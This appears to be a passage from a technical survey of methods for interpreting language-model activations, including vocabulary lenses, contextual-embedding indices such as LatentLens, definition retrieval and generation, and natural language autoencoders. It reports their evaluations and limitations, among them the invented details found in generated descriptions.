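All of these output lenses describe a vector by the words it makes likely, so they can miss other information it encodes. One prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained the word "crookedly". At the fragment *ook*, the J-lens returned *orange*, *fruit* and *imagine* in the middle layers, and *edly*, the rest of the word, in the last few. None of these tokens relates to being crooked. They reflect the side task and then the next token, so they reveal very little about how the model represents *crookedly*.

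The J-lens averages over all later positions, which should make it less tied to the next token than the logit lens. But Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects itself and later positions, and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of the strong effects were on the same position or one close by, especially in the later layers. A few positions also affected many others, or were affected by many. Averaging over only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made the lens better at finding unspoken steps.

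Vocabulary tokens mostly fail to capture grammar. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to features from a sparse autoencoder and measured how sharply each feature's scores peaked on a few tokens. Most features had no clear peak. Even at the layer with the most sharply peaked features, they made up only about 15%, excluding those that merely promote the next token. Many of the features without a clear peak dealt with syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, and their top tokens had no visible connection with what they did.

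Ostrow and colleagues offer an explanation. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

length of J_ℓ v = (size of the effect) × (steadiness across token positions) × (consistency across contexts)

where the last two factors lie between 0 and 1. A document's topic has a steady effect from one token to the next, so the average preserves it. The type of word changes all the time, and the average suppresses it. None of the three factors measures how much of the variation in the vectors a direction accounts for. This fits the finding that sums of about 25 J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance.

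A list also does not show how its items are related. A list containing *spider*, *legs* and *eight* may mean that the model has worked out how many legs a spider has, or only that all three ideas are present. The list also depends partly on the text used to fit the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that two lenses that differ only in this text can return different tokens for the same vector. The logit lens avoids this problem because it needs no fitting.

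### Words and phrases of several tokens

The most obvious gap in the vocabulary is that many concepts have no token of their own. For a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, Gong and colleagues found *black* at rank 8 in the J-lens readout of Llama-3.1-8B. A reader who knows that the answer is "event horizon" will read it as the start of *black hole*, but the same token could begin *black coffee*. Adding or averaging the vectors of several tokens doesn't solve this, because it gives *black hole* and *hole black* the same vector.

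In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe two extensions. The template lens builds a vector for each of about 12,700 common words:

1. Have Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it.
2. Run the model on the passages and average its vectors at the last position, which gives μ_w for the word w.
3. Subtract the average over the other words, and correct for the directions in which the vectors vary a great deal anyway.

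In symbols, with μ for the overall average, Σ for the matrix of variances and covariances, and a small constant λ that keeps the calculation stable,

template(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The resulting vector points from contexts in general towards contexts in which the model is about to produce w. Under the same Gaussian assumption as before, it approximates a J-lens vector, but computing it doesn't require the derivative of a whole word's probability. Where the J-lens found only *phot*, the template lens returned *photosynthesis*. Swapping the templates of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. On 126 prompts whose unspoken concept was one to four tokens long, the J-lens got much worse as the concept got longer, while the template lens stayed about the same.

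The template lens shares some of the tuned lens's weaknesses because both are fitted to what comes next. In early layers, it sometimes already gives the model's final answer. A few words also came up for many texts that they had no apparent relevance to, and the researchers deleted them from the list. Each new word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

The second extension, the oracle lens, does not need a list. One auxiliary model learns to turn any phrase into a template vector and is then frozen. A second is trained with reinforcement learning to propose phrases whose template vectors, added with positive weights, reconstruct the vector being explained. For code that deletes dictionary entries inside a loop, the proposed phrases included "delete keys while iterating". The oracle lens is close to methods that generate descriptions because the second model writes its own phrases, but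 a phrase counts only if its fixed vector helps the reconstruction. On average, the oracle lens explained 31% of the variance, after the same correction as in step 3.

Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens aims to produce phrases with less computation. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as *black*, and has the model expand them into candidate phrases, using the original prompt as context. It then puts each candidate into a fixed text, which consists of an instruction to remember the concept followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. The anchor for the phrase is the model's vectors during this unrelated statement, minus their usual values. To test these anchors, the researchers split 500 single-token words in two, as in *air* and *port*, and looked for the original J-lens vector nearest to each anchor. It belonged to the right word in at least 98% of cases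 in all five models. Using only the first fragment, or averaging the two, found the right word in at most 67% of cases.

On 2,400 prompts that each implied a multi-token concept without naming it, Concept Lens ranked the concept in its top ten at one or more middle layers in 36.6% of cases when built on the J-lens and 54.5% when built on the R-lens. The template lens did so in 21.7%, even with a list of 38,400 entries, mainly because the list contained only 25.7% of the concepts. With the right phrase added to the candidates, the template lens succeeded in 67.5 to 80.8% of cases, depending on the model, and the J-lens version of Concept Lens in 80.2 to 98.8%. Most failures therefore occurred because the right anchor was missing from the reference set. Some may not be failures of the lens, since the model may not represent *black hole* on the way to its answer even when the prompt implies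 it.

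## Phrases and sentences in context as anchors

The vocabulary supplies anchors only for the two ends of a model. Using them in between means either correcting for what the layers do, as the J-lens is meant to do, or hoping that no correction is necessary. Alternatively, one can take anchors from the middle of the model by running it on readable text, storing the contextual embedding of each token, and comparing h with those embeddings. If the first few layers only rotated every vector in the same way, a contextual anchor would rotate with h and keep its cosine with it, while an anchor from the embedding matrix would not rotate. Real layers do much more than rotate, but a contextual anchor has at least gone through the same processing as the vector it explains.

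Contextual anchors also help with concepts that have no token of their own, such as *black hole*. The vector at *hole* in a sentence about black holes differs from the one in a sentence about roadworks. Each vector can be an anchor, and readers can tell from its sentence which kind of hole it represents.

### An index of substitute words

Storing a vector for every word in a large corpus takes a lot of space. Eyal, Sadde and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction*, calculated that BERT's vectors for English Wikipedia would fill more than 8 terabytes. They stored words instead. For any position in a sentence, BERT can score every word in its vocabulary as a possible filler, and the best-scoring words are substitutes for the original. Five substitutes for each position took less than 20 gigabytes. The method has four steps:

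1. Store the five most probable substitutes for each occurrence of a word, leaving out function words and reducing the rest to their dictionary forms.
2. For each word, take up to 1,000 occurrences and link any two substitutes that BERT proposed for the same occurrence.
3. Divide this network into groups of closely linked substitutes. Each group represents one sense.
4. Assign every remaining occurrence to the sense whose substitutes overlap most with its own.

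The measure of overlap is the number of words that two lists share, divided by the number of different words in both together. *Bass* came out with five senses. The leading substitutes for one were *tenor*, *baritone*, *voice*, *soprano* and *singer*, and for another *bassist*, *guitar*, *lead*, *drum* and *rhythm*. Take an occurrence with the substitutes *tenor*, *baritone*, *lead*, *opera* and *soprano*. Using only these short lists, its overlap is 3/7 ≈ 0.43 with the voice and 1/9 ≈ 0.11 with the guitar. (The real lists have up to 100 words.)

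Two people labelled 20 ambiguous words in 2,000 Wikipedia passages without seeing these senses. The automatic labels reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.5 out of 100, compared with 49.7 for always choosing the most frequent sense. Processing all of Wikipedia cost less than $150.

The groups are not always coherent. *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction* (Amrami and Goldberg, 2019), which describes the smaller-scale method behind this index, shows one group for *strike* that combines a columnist who "strikes again" with political radicals who struck in 1868. One group for *wait* contains unrelated leftover sentences.

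The senses also depend on the corpus. In medical abstracts, Eyal and colleagues found a sense of *race* with the substitutes *pcr*, *clone* and *sequence*. This sense, a laboratory technique for studying RNA, did not appear among the Wikipedia senses. *Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) later applied the method to 6,497 widely used words in scholarly papers to look for discipline-specific meanings.

### How LatentLens works

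Krojer and colleagues mention the Wikipedia index as earlier work related to their own method, LatentLens, although they describe it as an index of embeddings when it actually contains substitute words. LatentLens does store embeddings:

1. Run a language model on 2.99 million short captions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". They come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with descriptions of their parts.
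2. Store the vectors of the captions' tokens at eight layers, from the first to the last but one. Keep at most 20 randomly chosen occurrences of each vocabulary token, so that common words don't fill the index.
3. Compute the cosine of h with every stored vector, whichever layer that vector comes from.
4. Return the captions of the best matches, with the matching token marked. If the token is a fragment, join it to its neighbours, so that *b*, *elf* and *ry* become *belfry*.

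These models process text from left to right, so in the result "the blue shirt the **bald** man has on", the three words after "bald" had no effect on the match and are not part of the explanation.

Building the index takes about 13 hours per language model, including two hours of GPU time to process the captions. The index occupies 26 gigabytes at one byte per number, and a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image. Each model needs its own index because vectors from different models can't be compared directly.

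### Tests on image tokens

Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens to explain how images are represented inside language models. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns each small patch of an image into a vector. A connector, usually a small neural network, converts this into a vector of the size the language model expects. The resulting vector, called an image token, enters the language model where a word's starting vector would otherwise go. An image token has no entry in the vocabulary, but a person can judge an explanation of it by looking at the patch.

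The study covered 15 models. Nine paired one of three language models with one of three vision encoders, and for these the researchers trained only the connector and left the language model unchanged. The other six were existing vision-language models.

GPT-5, acting as judge, received the picture, with a red box around the patch and its immediate surroundings, and the five best-matching words. It checked whether each word named something visible in the box, expressed a related idea, or described something elsewhere in the picture. The token counted as interpretable if at least one word did any of these.

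To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. The judge agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.68, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%. A κ of 0.68 is usually considered substantial agreement, though the labellers had also designed the method.

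Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with input embeddings as anchors, and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine controlled models, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of tokens interpretable in the lower layers, but 60 to 80% near the output of the models built on the language model OLMo. For OLMo with the vision encoder CLIP, 25% of tokens were interpretable with the tuned lens, 34% with the logit lens, and 72% with LatentLens.

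These percentages depend on a lenient standard, as two side experiments on OLMo with CLIP show. In the first, 12% of tokens already passed after 100 of the 12,000 training steps, when the connector had barely learned anything. In the second, the researchers trained the connector on a task in which the model only had to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. About 38% of tokens still passed, because of a few generic words such as *background*, *upper* and *outside*. An average of 68% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the patches received a specific description.

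The same judge evaluated all three methods, but the methods used different sets of words. LatentLens can only return words from captions, most of which could describe some picture, while the vocabulary also contains fragments of words and pieces of code. The comparison therefore changes both the kind of vector and the list of candidates, and doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap.

Among the existing models, LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B and 78% on Molmo-72B, where input embeddings came close with 70%. It averaged only 33 to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026 the researchers traced the drops in these two models and a third to hubs, which are anchors that came up for most image tokens whatever the picture showed. A correction raised the scores to roughly 50 to 80% across the layers.

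### Early image tokens and middle-layer text

The argument for contextual anchors suggests that a vector should be closest to text from its own layer. For image tokens, this was true only from the middle layers onwards. At the language model's input, most of their nearest text vectors came from later layers. With OLMo and the vision encoder SigLIP, these were mainly from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six existing models.

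This is probably because the vision encoder has already processed an image token before it enters the language model, so the token is more like a word after several layers of processing than a word's input embedding. An index that held only text from the same layer would have missed many of the best anchors.

In the nine controlled models, image tokens changed little as they passed through the language model. Their cosine similarity with their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The scores are therefore steady across layers partly because the vectors being read are almost the same. Text tokens would be a harder test because they change far more.

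### What the sentences add

In one photograph of a church tower, LatentLens returned descriptions such as "large tower with **clocks**" at every layer shown. The logit lens gave some interpretable words, but only at a late layer. For an image token covering the printed word *couch*, LatentLens returned *couch*, while the logit lens returned *es* or *potato*, which are continuations of the word.

The main scores do not measure the benefit of the sentences, because the judge was given only the matching words. When Krojer and colleagues gave it whole sentences, it became less reliable and found connections where there might be none. They instead took 50 cases where the judge had already accepted the best match and labelled by hand whether the preceding words helped. The preceding words helped in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%. For example, *clocks* alone omits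 the stone tower and the gold colour that another matching caption mentioned. Since the sample contains only successful matches, the sentences could well be misleading more often in general.

Long captions are also hard to interpret because the output doesn't indicate which parts apply to the patch. One match for the word *behind* was a caption about two people posing in aprons at an event with a large blue car parked in the background. A single patch is unlikely to contain all of that.

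### The effect of the corpus

To find out how many anchors are necessary, Krojer and colleagues kept random samples of the stored vectors and repeated the evaluation on three of their models:

| Share of the index kept | Image tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

With 1% of the index, which takes up about 250 megabytes, the score was only four points lower than with all of it. But the judge accepts any related word, so the scores in the table are a weak measure of how precise the descriptions are. An index without a caption about clocks may still contain one about a tower, and the judge would accept either. The researchers therefore expect a smaller corpus to give coarser descriptions.

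Even the full index can lack a good context for a word. In a small experiment on 20 image tokens, GPT-4o rewrote the words before the matching token over six rounds, and the researchers kept the versions with the highest cosine. This found a closer match in 17 cases, though the average gain was only 0.017. In one case, the cosine rose from 0.415 for a caption about a white and black building with a peaked roof to 0.463 for "grand arched beige **building**". In seven cases a different word moved into first place, so the original ranking depended partly on which 20 occurrences of each word were in the index.

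The subject matter of the corpus also matters. Between 45 and 50% of all neighbours were nouns. This may reflect the image tokens, but it could equally come from the corpus, since captions mostly name objects. Krojer and colleagues also warn that the descriptions may be less meaningful for scientific images or non-Western settings, which the captions cover poorly.

Retraining the connector from a different random seed also changed the neighbours. The share of interpretable tokens stayed almost the same, but on average only 2.5 of the five matching tokens were unchanged. The new ones were usually similar in meaning to those they replaced. The neighbours of static embeddings also varied in this way between training runs.

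### Newer lenses and tests of use

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions are related to what a model goes on to write. One of their results suggests that readable neighbours do not guarantee good performance. Models with the vision encoder DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, had image tokens about as interpretable as those of models with the other two encoders, but their captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the others.

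A later method makes such a test possible, but uses vocabulary tokens as its anchors. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for the parts of attention that copy a written word out of a picture. Attention in each layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, and each head h multiplies what it reads by two matrices, W_V and W_O. The researchers added up these products for the 10% of heads most involved in reading words:

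L = sum of W_O W_V over the selected heads

They then applied the logit lens to La instead of to the vector a. Although they had selected the heads for reading text, the resulting words also described patches without text, such as *cloud* for a patch of sky.

Feucht and colleagues rebuilt LatentLens for four newer or larger models and compared it with their own lens, using the same kind of GPT-5 judge. Some of LatentLens's nearest neighbours were blank tokens, especially in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, so they searched for 32 neighbours and kept the first five that contained a word. Their lens did about as well as LatentLens on three models and was 40.5 points ahead on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Hubs had spoiled LatentLens's results on that model, and the correction, which came two months after the comparison, might narrow the gap. The other three results still show that vocabulary anchors can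 match contextual ones once a suitable transformation aligns the vectors with them. In that case, LatentLens's main remaining advantage is that it shows the sentence around each match.

They also used L in reverse to find a direction for a concept inside the model. In every image token, they removed the component along one concept's direction and added a proportional amount of another's. After they replaced *ant* with *iPod*, Qwen3-VL-2B described a photograph of an ant as a reddish-brown iPod resting on a plant stem. This is evidence that the model uses these directions when it describes pictures, but testing whether it uses LatentLens's neighbours would need a separate experiment.

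*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) also avoids a separate set of contextual anchors. It lets the model continue its computation from the chosen vector but blocks attention to every other token, so the output can depend only on that vector. The tests have known answers, such as the colour or identity of an object. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the correct word was among the top ten in 54.7% of cases on average, against 25.1% for Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue. The other baselines were the logit lens, the J-lens and input embeddings, so these results don't show how *iLens* compares with LatentLens.

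### Speech, latent reasoning and ordinary text

Spoken words offer a stricter test than picture patches because each has one correct transcription. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models trained on sequences that switch between text and units of recorded speech. To adapt LatentLens, they averaged each word's vectors at each layer over all its occurrences in a text corpus, then ranked the words by cosine similarity to each speech token. Averaging discards the sentence context, so the explanation is again a list of words.

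A word counted as found if it was among the top ten for any of its speech tokens at any layer. The figures are percentages of words found, first for short synthetic statements of fact and then for natural speech:

| Model | Synthetic: contextual anchors | Synthetic: logit lens | Natural: contextual anchors | Natural: logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, one third mixed sequences | 68.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
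| Llama 3.2, two thirds mixed sequences | 71.9 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5, one third mixed sequences | 58.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.8 |

Contextual anchors did better than the logit lens on the synthetic sentences but worse on natural speech in both Llama models. Their task was easier, because their reference set consisted of the words under test plus random others, while the logit lens had to choose from the whole vocabulary. Trained classifiers found 87 to 89% of the words for the first and third models in the table, so the vectors contained more information about the spoken words than either method recovered. Sternberg and colleagues point out that these results don't show that the models use the transcriptions.

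Anchors could also help explain latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in a series of vectors without writing out the steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares these vectors with the hidden states of an equivalent model that does write its steps, and reports that the two sets align closely. Like LatentLens, it uses contextual embeddings as reference points, but it matches each vector with a step chosen in advance rather than searching a corpus for the best description. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) uses vocabulary tokens instead. It supports an earlier finding that these tokens can reveal reasoning steps in maths problems. But it also finds that Coconut, a latent reasoning model, can solve a set of logic questions without any of its reasoning vectors, so readable content in those vectors would not explain its answers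 to them.

The image results show that a search among contextual embeddings can find meaning in vectors that have no word of their own, but not that it correctly explains the vectors of words in ordinary text. In the low layers, the closest match for *bank* will usually be *bank* in some other sentence, as in the early BERT example, so nearly all of the explanation has to come from the context. In the high layers, two vectors may be close only because the same word is likely to follow. There is a hint of this in the speech experiments, where the contextual anchors for 20 to 41% of the words, depending on the model and recordings, also listed the next word in the sentence among the top ten.

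The LatentLens software supports text-only models and replaces the captions with a broader corpus. A language model wrote the corpus's 117,000 sentences, about five for each of 23,000 common concepts. Ready-made indices are available for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and each takes up 15 to 32 gigabytes. Krojer and colleagues leave validating this corpus to a forthcoming paper.

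## Dictionary definitions and generated descriptions

A dictionary definition would be a clearer anchor than a sentence from a corpus, because it states a word's meaning instead of leaving the reader to work it out from use. But a definition's vector isn't directly comparable with a word's. The definition "pull curtains shut or open" doesn't contain the word *draw*, and a model's training doesn't force its vectors for that phrase to lie near its vector for *draw* in a sentence about curtains. *What Does This Word Mean?* (Chang and Chen, 2019) therefore trains a map from word vectors to definition vectors.

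### Retrieving a definition

Chang and Chen used a pretrained sentence encoder to turn each definition in an Oxford dictionary into a vector y. They then trained a neural network f on example sentences, so that its output for a word in a sentence would be close to the vector of the right definition. Training minimised

|f(x) − y|²

where x is the input for that word. To explain a new occurrence, they computed f(x) and returned the definitions with the nearest vectors. They searched all 79,030 definitions, not only the word's own entry, because words can acquire meanings that their entries lack.

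The input x combined the word's contextual embedding, from BERT or the older model ELMo, with its static fastText vector, which identifies the word regardless of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right definition ranked first. In the second row, a vector for the whole sentence replaces the word's contextual embedding.

| Input | Words seen in training | Unseen words |
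|---|---|---|
| Static vector only | 33.3 | 1.8 |
| Static vector and sentence vector | 59.4 | 2.0 |
| Static vector and ELMo | 67.0 | 2.0 |
| Static vector and BERT-base | 74.8 | 3.3 |
| Static vector and BERT-large | 73.9 | 3.5 |

For the seen words, training had already paired the same word with the same definition, but in different sentences. The static vector narrows the choice to that word's definitions, and the contextual embedding has to select one. It does this fairly well, since adding BERT-base raises the score from 33.3% to 74.8%. Less common senses seem to be harder, because the score falls to 63.3% when every sense of a word counts equally.

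The network could not use this shortcut on the 1,000 unseen words, and its score of 3.3% suggests that it mostly learned which definitions belong to which words. But it also learned something more general, because a random guess would be right only about 0.0013% of the time, and the correct definition was among the top ten 14.4% of the time. The test is also strict, since a near-synonym of the right definition counts as an error. Still, anyone using the network to explain the vector of a new word would usually get the wrong definition.

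The static vector also makes it less clear what the retrieved definition explains. When Chang and Chen used only the contextual embedding, scores dropped sharply, although on seen words they stayed 7% above those of the static vector alone. Much of the 74.8% therefore depends on the static vector, which identifies the word to define, rather than on the contextual embedding that the definition is supposed to explain.

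One of the unseen words was *draw*, in a sentence containing "draw the curtains and shut the day out". The first definition returned was "arrange something carefully into a particular shape or position", the second was about arranging objects in a zigzag, and the third was about drawing a circle round something. The first is slightly related to moving curtains, but a reader who saw only the list would never guess that the sentence was about them. The correct definition was in the dictionary, so the map put the vector in the wrong place. For a sentence about writing and drawing, the correct definition came first, and for one about golf, all three definitions involved a ball. The map therefore separated the three senses, though it found the exact definition for only one.

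Chang and Chen tested this ability on pairs of sentences that share a word. They predicted that the word had the same sense in both if the two lists of ten definitions had any definition in common. Their predictions were right in 68.6% of cases, against 58.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

### Writing a definition

A language model can write a definition instead of choosing one. In 2017, Noraset and colleagues trained a network to do this from a word's static vector. Chang and Chen compared this network with their own retrieval from static vectors, using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with the reference definition. Retrieval scored 28.4 and generation 21.6 on seen words; on unseen words, the scores were 4.6 and 1.7. BLEU favours retrieval, though, because a correctly retrieved definition matches the reference word for word, while a good paraphrase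 scores poorly.

*Vec2Gloss* (Tseng, Ku and colleagues, 2023) generates definitions from a single contextual embedding. It is based on mT5, in which an encoder reads a text and a decoder writes another. The decoder can normally use the encoder's vectors for the whole sentence. Tseng and colleagues gave it only the average of the target word's vectors, so it could not simply rephrase the sentence. They trained the model on 76,969 example sentences with definitions from Chinese Wordnet, a dictionary database with fairly standardised wording.

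Five native speakers read a definition, chose the matching word from four options, and rated how well the definition explained the word and whether it was well-formed:

| Source of the definition | Right word chosen | Explains the word (1–5) | Well-formed (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wordnet | 95% | 4.47 | 4.82 |
| Vec2Gloss, words in Chinese Wordnet | 88% | 3.51 | 4.58 |
| Vec2Gloss, new words | 86% | 2.53 | 4.51 |

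The definitions of new words are almost as well-formed as the others but explain much less, so a reader can't judge their accuracy from how they are written. For new nouns, the explanation rating was only 1.92. The raters still chose the right word 86% of the time, probably because the alternatives were random words of the same class, which even a vague definition can rule out.

Some words in a generated definition come from the vector, and others come from the decoder's knowledge of how definitions usually continue. To separate the two, Tseng and colleagues took the probability of each token, p_full, and measured how it changed when they replaced the vector with that of another word of the same class (p_rep) or hid the preceding part of the definition (p_mask):

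dependence on the vector = −log(p_rep / p_full)

dependence on the preceding text = −log(p_mask / p_full)

For example, if replacing the vector lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the token's dependence on the vector is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If the probability stays at 0.8, the dependence is zero. In a sample of adverb definitions, prepositions and negations depended relatively strongly on the vector, while verbs such as "occur" and "make" depended more on the preceding text. Those verbs are therefore weak evidence about what the vector represents.

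Vec2Gloss is limited as an explanation of an existing model because training changed the encoder as well as the decoder. The vectors it describes are ones the encoder learned to produce when it was trained to generate definitions.

In *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation*, Giulianelli, Luden and colleagues (2023) generated definitions from text rather than from a vector. They trained Flan-T5, a language model, further on dictionary entries, then gave it a sentence followed by a question such as "What is the definition of draftee?" The answer describes how the sentence uses the word, which may differ from what another model's embedding of the word represents.

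To label word senses for historians of language, one team used sentences from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010 that had already been grouped by sense using human judgements. They generated a definition of the word as used in each sentence, converted the definitions into vectors with a sentence encoder, and labelled each group with the definition nearest to the group's average. The three main senses of *word* were labelled "a single spoken or written utterance", "information; news; reports" and "a promise, vow or statement".

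Five annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other, found 80% of such labels acceptable. They accepted 68% when the researchers instead used the definition generated for the most typical sentence, chosen by its token embedding. Similarity between definitions also matched human judgements of similarity between uses better than similarity between contextual embeddings did, though both correlations were weak (0.26 and 0.14).

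A good label can hide a badly formed group. One group of sentences for *ball* was labelled as a round, solid projectile used in shooting, but some of the sentences mentioned golf balls and ballpoint pens. Giulianelli and colleagues noticed the problem because the label was unusually similar to those of two other groups.

Fedorova, Kutuzov and Scherrer (2024), in *Definition generation for lexical semantic change detection*, later used the definitions as senses and compared how often each occurred in two periods. On five datasets in three languages, this method ranked words by change in meaning at least as well as earlier unsupervised sense-based methods did. A historian can also read the definitions to see how a word's meaning changed.

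### Asking a model to define arbitrary points

A language model will also write a definition for a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Matthew Watkins, posting as mwatkins, gave GPT-J the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", with an arbitrary vector in place of a token's starting vector. GPT-J is an older open model with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 coordinates per vector.

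He arranged the points by their distance from the centroid, which is the average of all the starting vectors. Nearly all tokens lie at a distance of about 1 from it. For the centroid itself, the model wrote "a person who is not a member of a group". At each of 112 distances he tried 100 random points, and a few themes kept coming back:

- members and non-members of groups, at almost every distance
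- the British royal family, the clergy and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints
- small, round, flat or yellowish-white things, and holes, mostly at distances between 2 and 200
- groups of people united by some common characteristic, beyond a distance of about 500

In a second post, *Mapping the semantic void II*, mwatkins (2024) moved in small steps from one token's vector to another's. From *radio* to *laundry*, the generated definition at first stayed "a broadcast medium that uses electromagnetic waves to convey information". At the halfway point it described a licensed broadcast station, then a place to buy or sell things, and then "a place where clothes are washed". For most of the 45 pairs he tried, the definition changed abruptly like this, with few blends of the two meanings. Sometimes an unrelated definition appeared in between. For example, the steps from *London* to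 *radio* included a definition about a place where people drink and socialise.

He also moved along a straight line from the centroid through *broccoli*. The definitions described a vegetable at distances from the centroid of about 0.53 to about 145, the latter well over a hundred times the token's distance from it. Slightly closer to the centroid than 0.53, the definition was "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family".

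Watkins suggested that the themes might reflect a crude "ontology" arranged in layers around the centroid. Several readers pointed out that the layers he had found at fixed distances are normal in spaces with thousands of dimensions, where nearly all random points lie at about the same distance from any given centre. This explains the tokens' distances from the centroid but not the definitions. One reader, Jan Kulveit, guessed that distances of 5 to 10 are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, which might explain why the definitions were most varied there.

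Jacob Drori proposed a mechanism for the generic definitions. An early attention step may mark the inserted vector as the thing to be defined, and a later one may use that mark to collect the information needed for the definition. Between these steps, the model rescales each vector to a standard size. If the inserted vector is very large, rescaling would shrink the mark to almost nothing, so the later step would have nothing to define and the model would write a generic definition. An inserted vector of zero would also leave nothing to define. Drori had not tested this idea.

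Watkins came to doubt explanations based on rescaling when he found that GPT-J also defines an empty pair of quotation marks as "a person who is a member of a group", with no inserted vector. But this result fits Drori's explanation quite well, since the empty quotation marks also contain nothing to define. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, another post, from 2024, reports many of the same definitions from fifteen other open models. One reader of that post pointed to programming queries, where an empty string can match everything or nothing. Another blamed always taking the most likely next word, which can turn a series of individually likely words into an oddly specific phrase.

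The effect of changing the prompt is further evidence that these are default answers. When the prompt was "According to the dictionary, '…' means", GPT-J mostly defined points very near the centroid as "to be" or "to become", instead of referring to people and groups. If the definitions described the points, a new prompt should have changed their wording much more than their meaning. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how GPT-J completes definitions than of what lies between its tokens.

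### Natural language autoencoders

A generated description needs some test of whether it depends on the vector. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed to test it by converting the description back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to explain:

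1. The verbalizer receives a vector h from a middle or late layer, in the place of a token's starting vector, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and computes a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make |h − ĥ|² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the same error smaller.

Because the researchers scale h to length 1, the error is closely related to cosine similarity. If ĥ also has length 1, then

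|h − ĥ|² = 2 − 2 cosine(h, ĥ)

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes which features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next, and both copies train on these summaries. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from their style. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

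The descriptions also became more informative during training, by up to a few points in some tests. A grader given only the descriptions of vectors from Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 83% of classification questions about the text after the warm start and 86% at the end of training. The researchers also changed *rabbit* to *mouse* in the description of a vector from a half-finished couplet and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change to the vector. The model then altered its rhyme about half the time.

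### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For the couplet, they quoted a line that did not exist, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one named a historical source that would have suited the subject but did not appear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more often true, so they advise reading for repeated themes.

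*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each autoencoder, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. But another language model could use the descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. In one example, the text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving somebody's real name, but the names it contained were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

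The 75% figure measures agreement with the source text, which is not quite the same as agreement with the vector. The vector may also encode predictions about what comes next or associations that the text never mentions, and a description of these would count as unsupported. However, this is unlikely to explain errors such as giving three different real names for one person.

The original study found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Separate tests on one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a similar result, with plausible claims falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training, although the judge gave partial credit. Model size or the amount of training data may explain the difference from the Claude results, but better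 reconstruction did not eliminate false claims in any of these experiments.

### Reconstruction as a test

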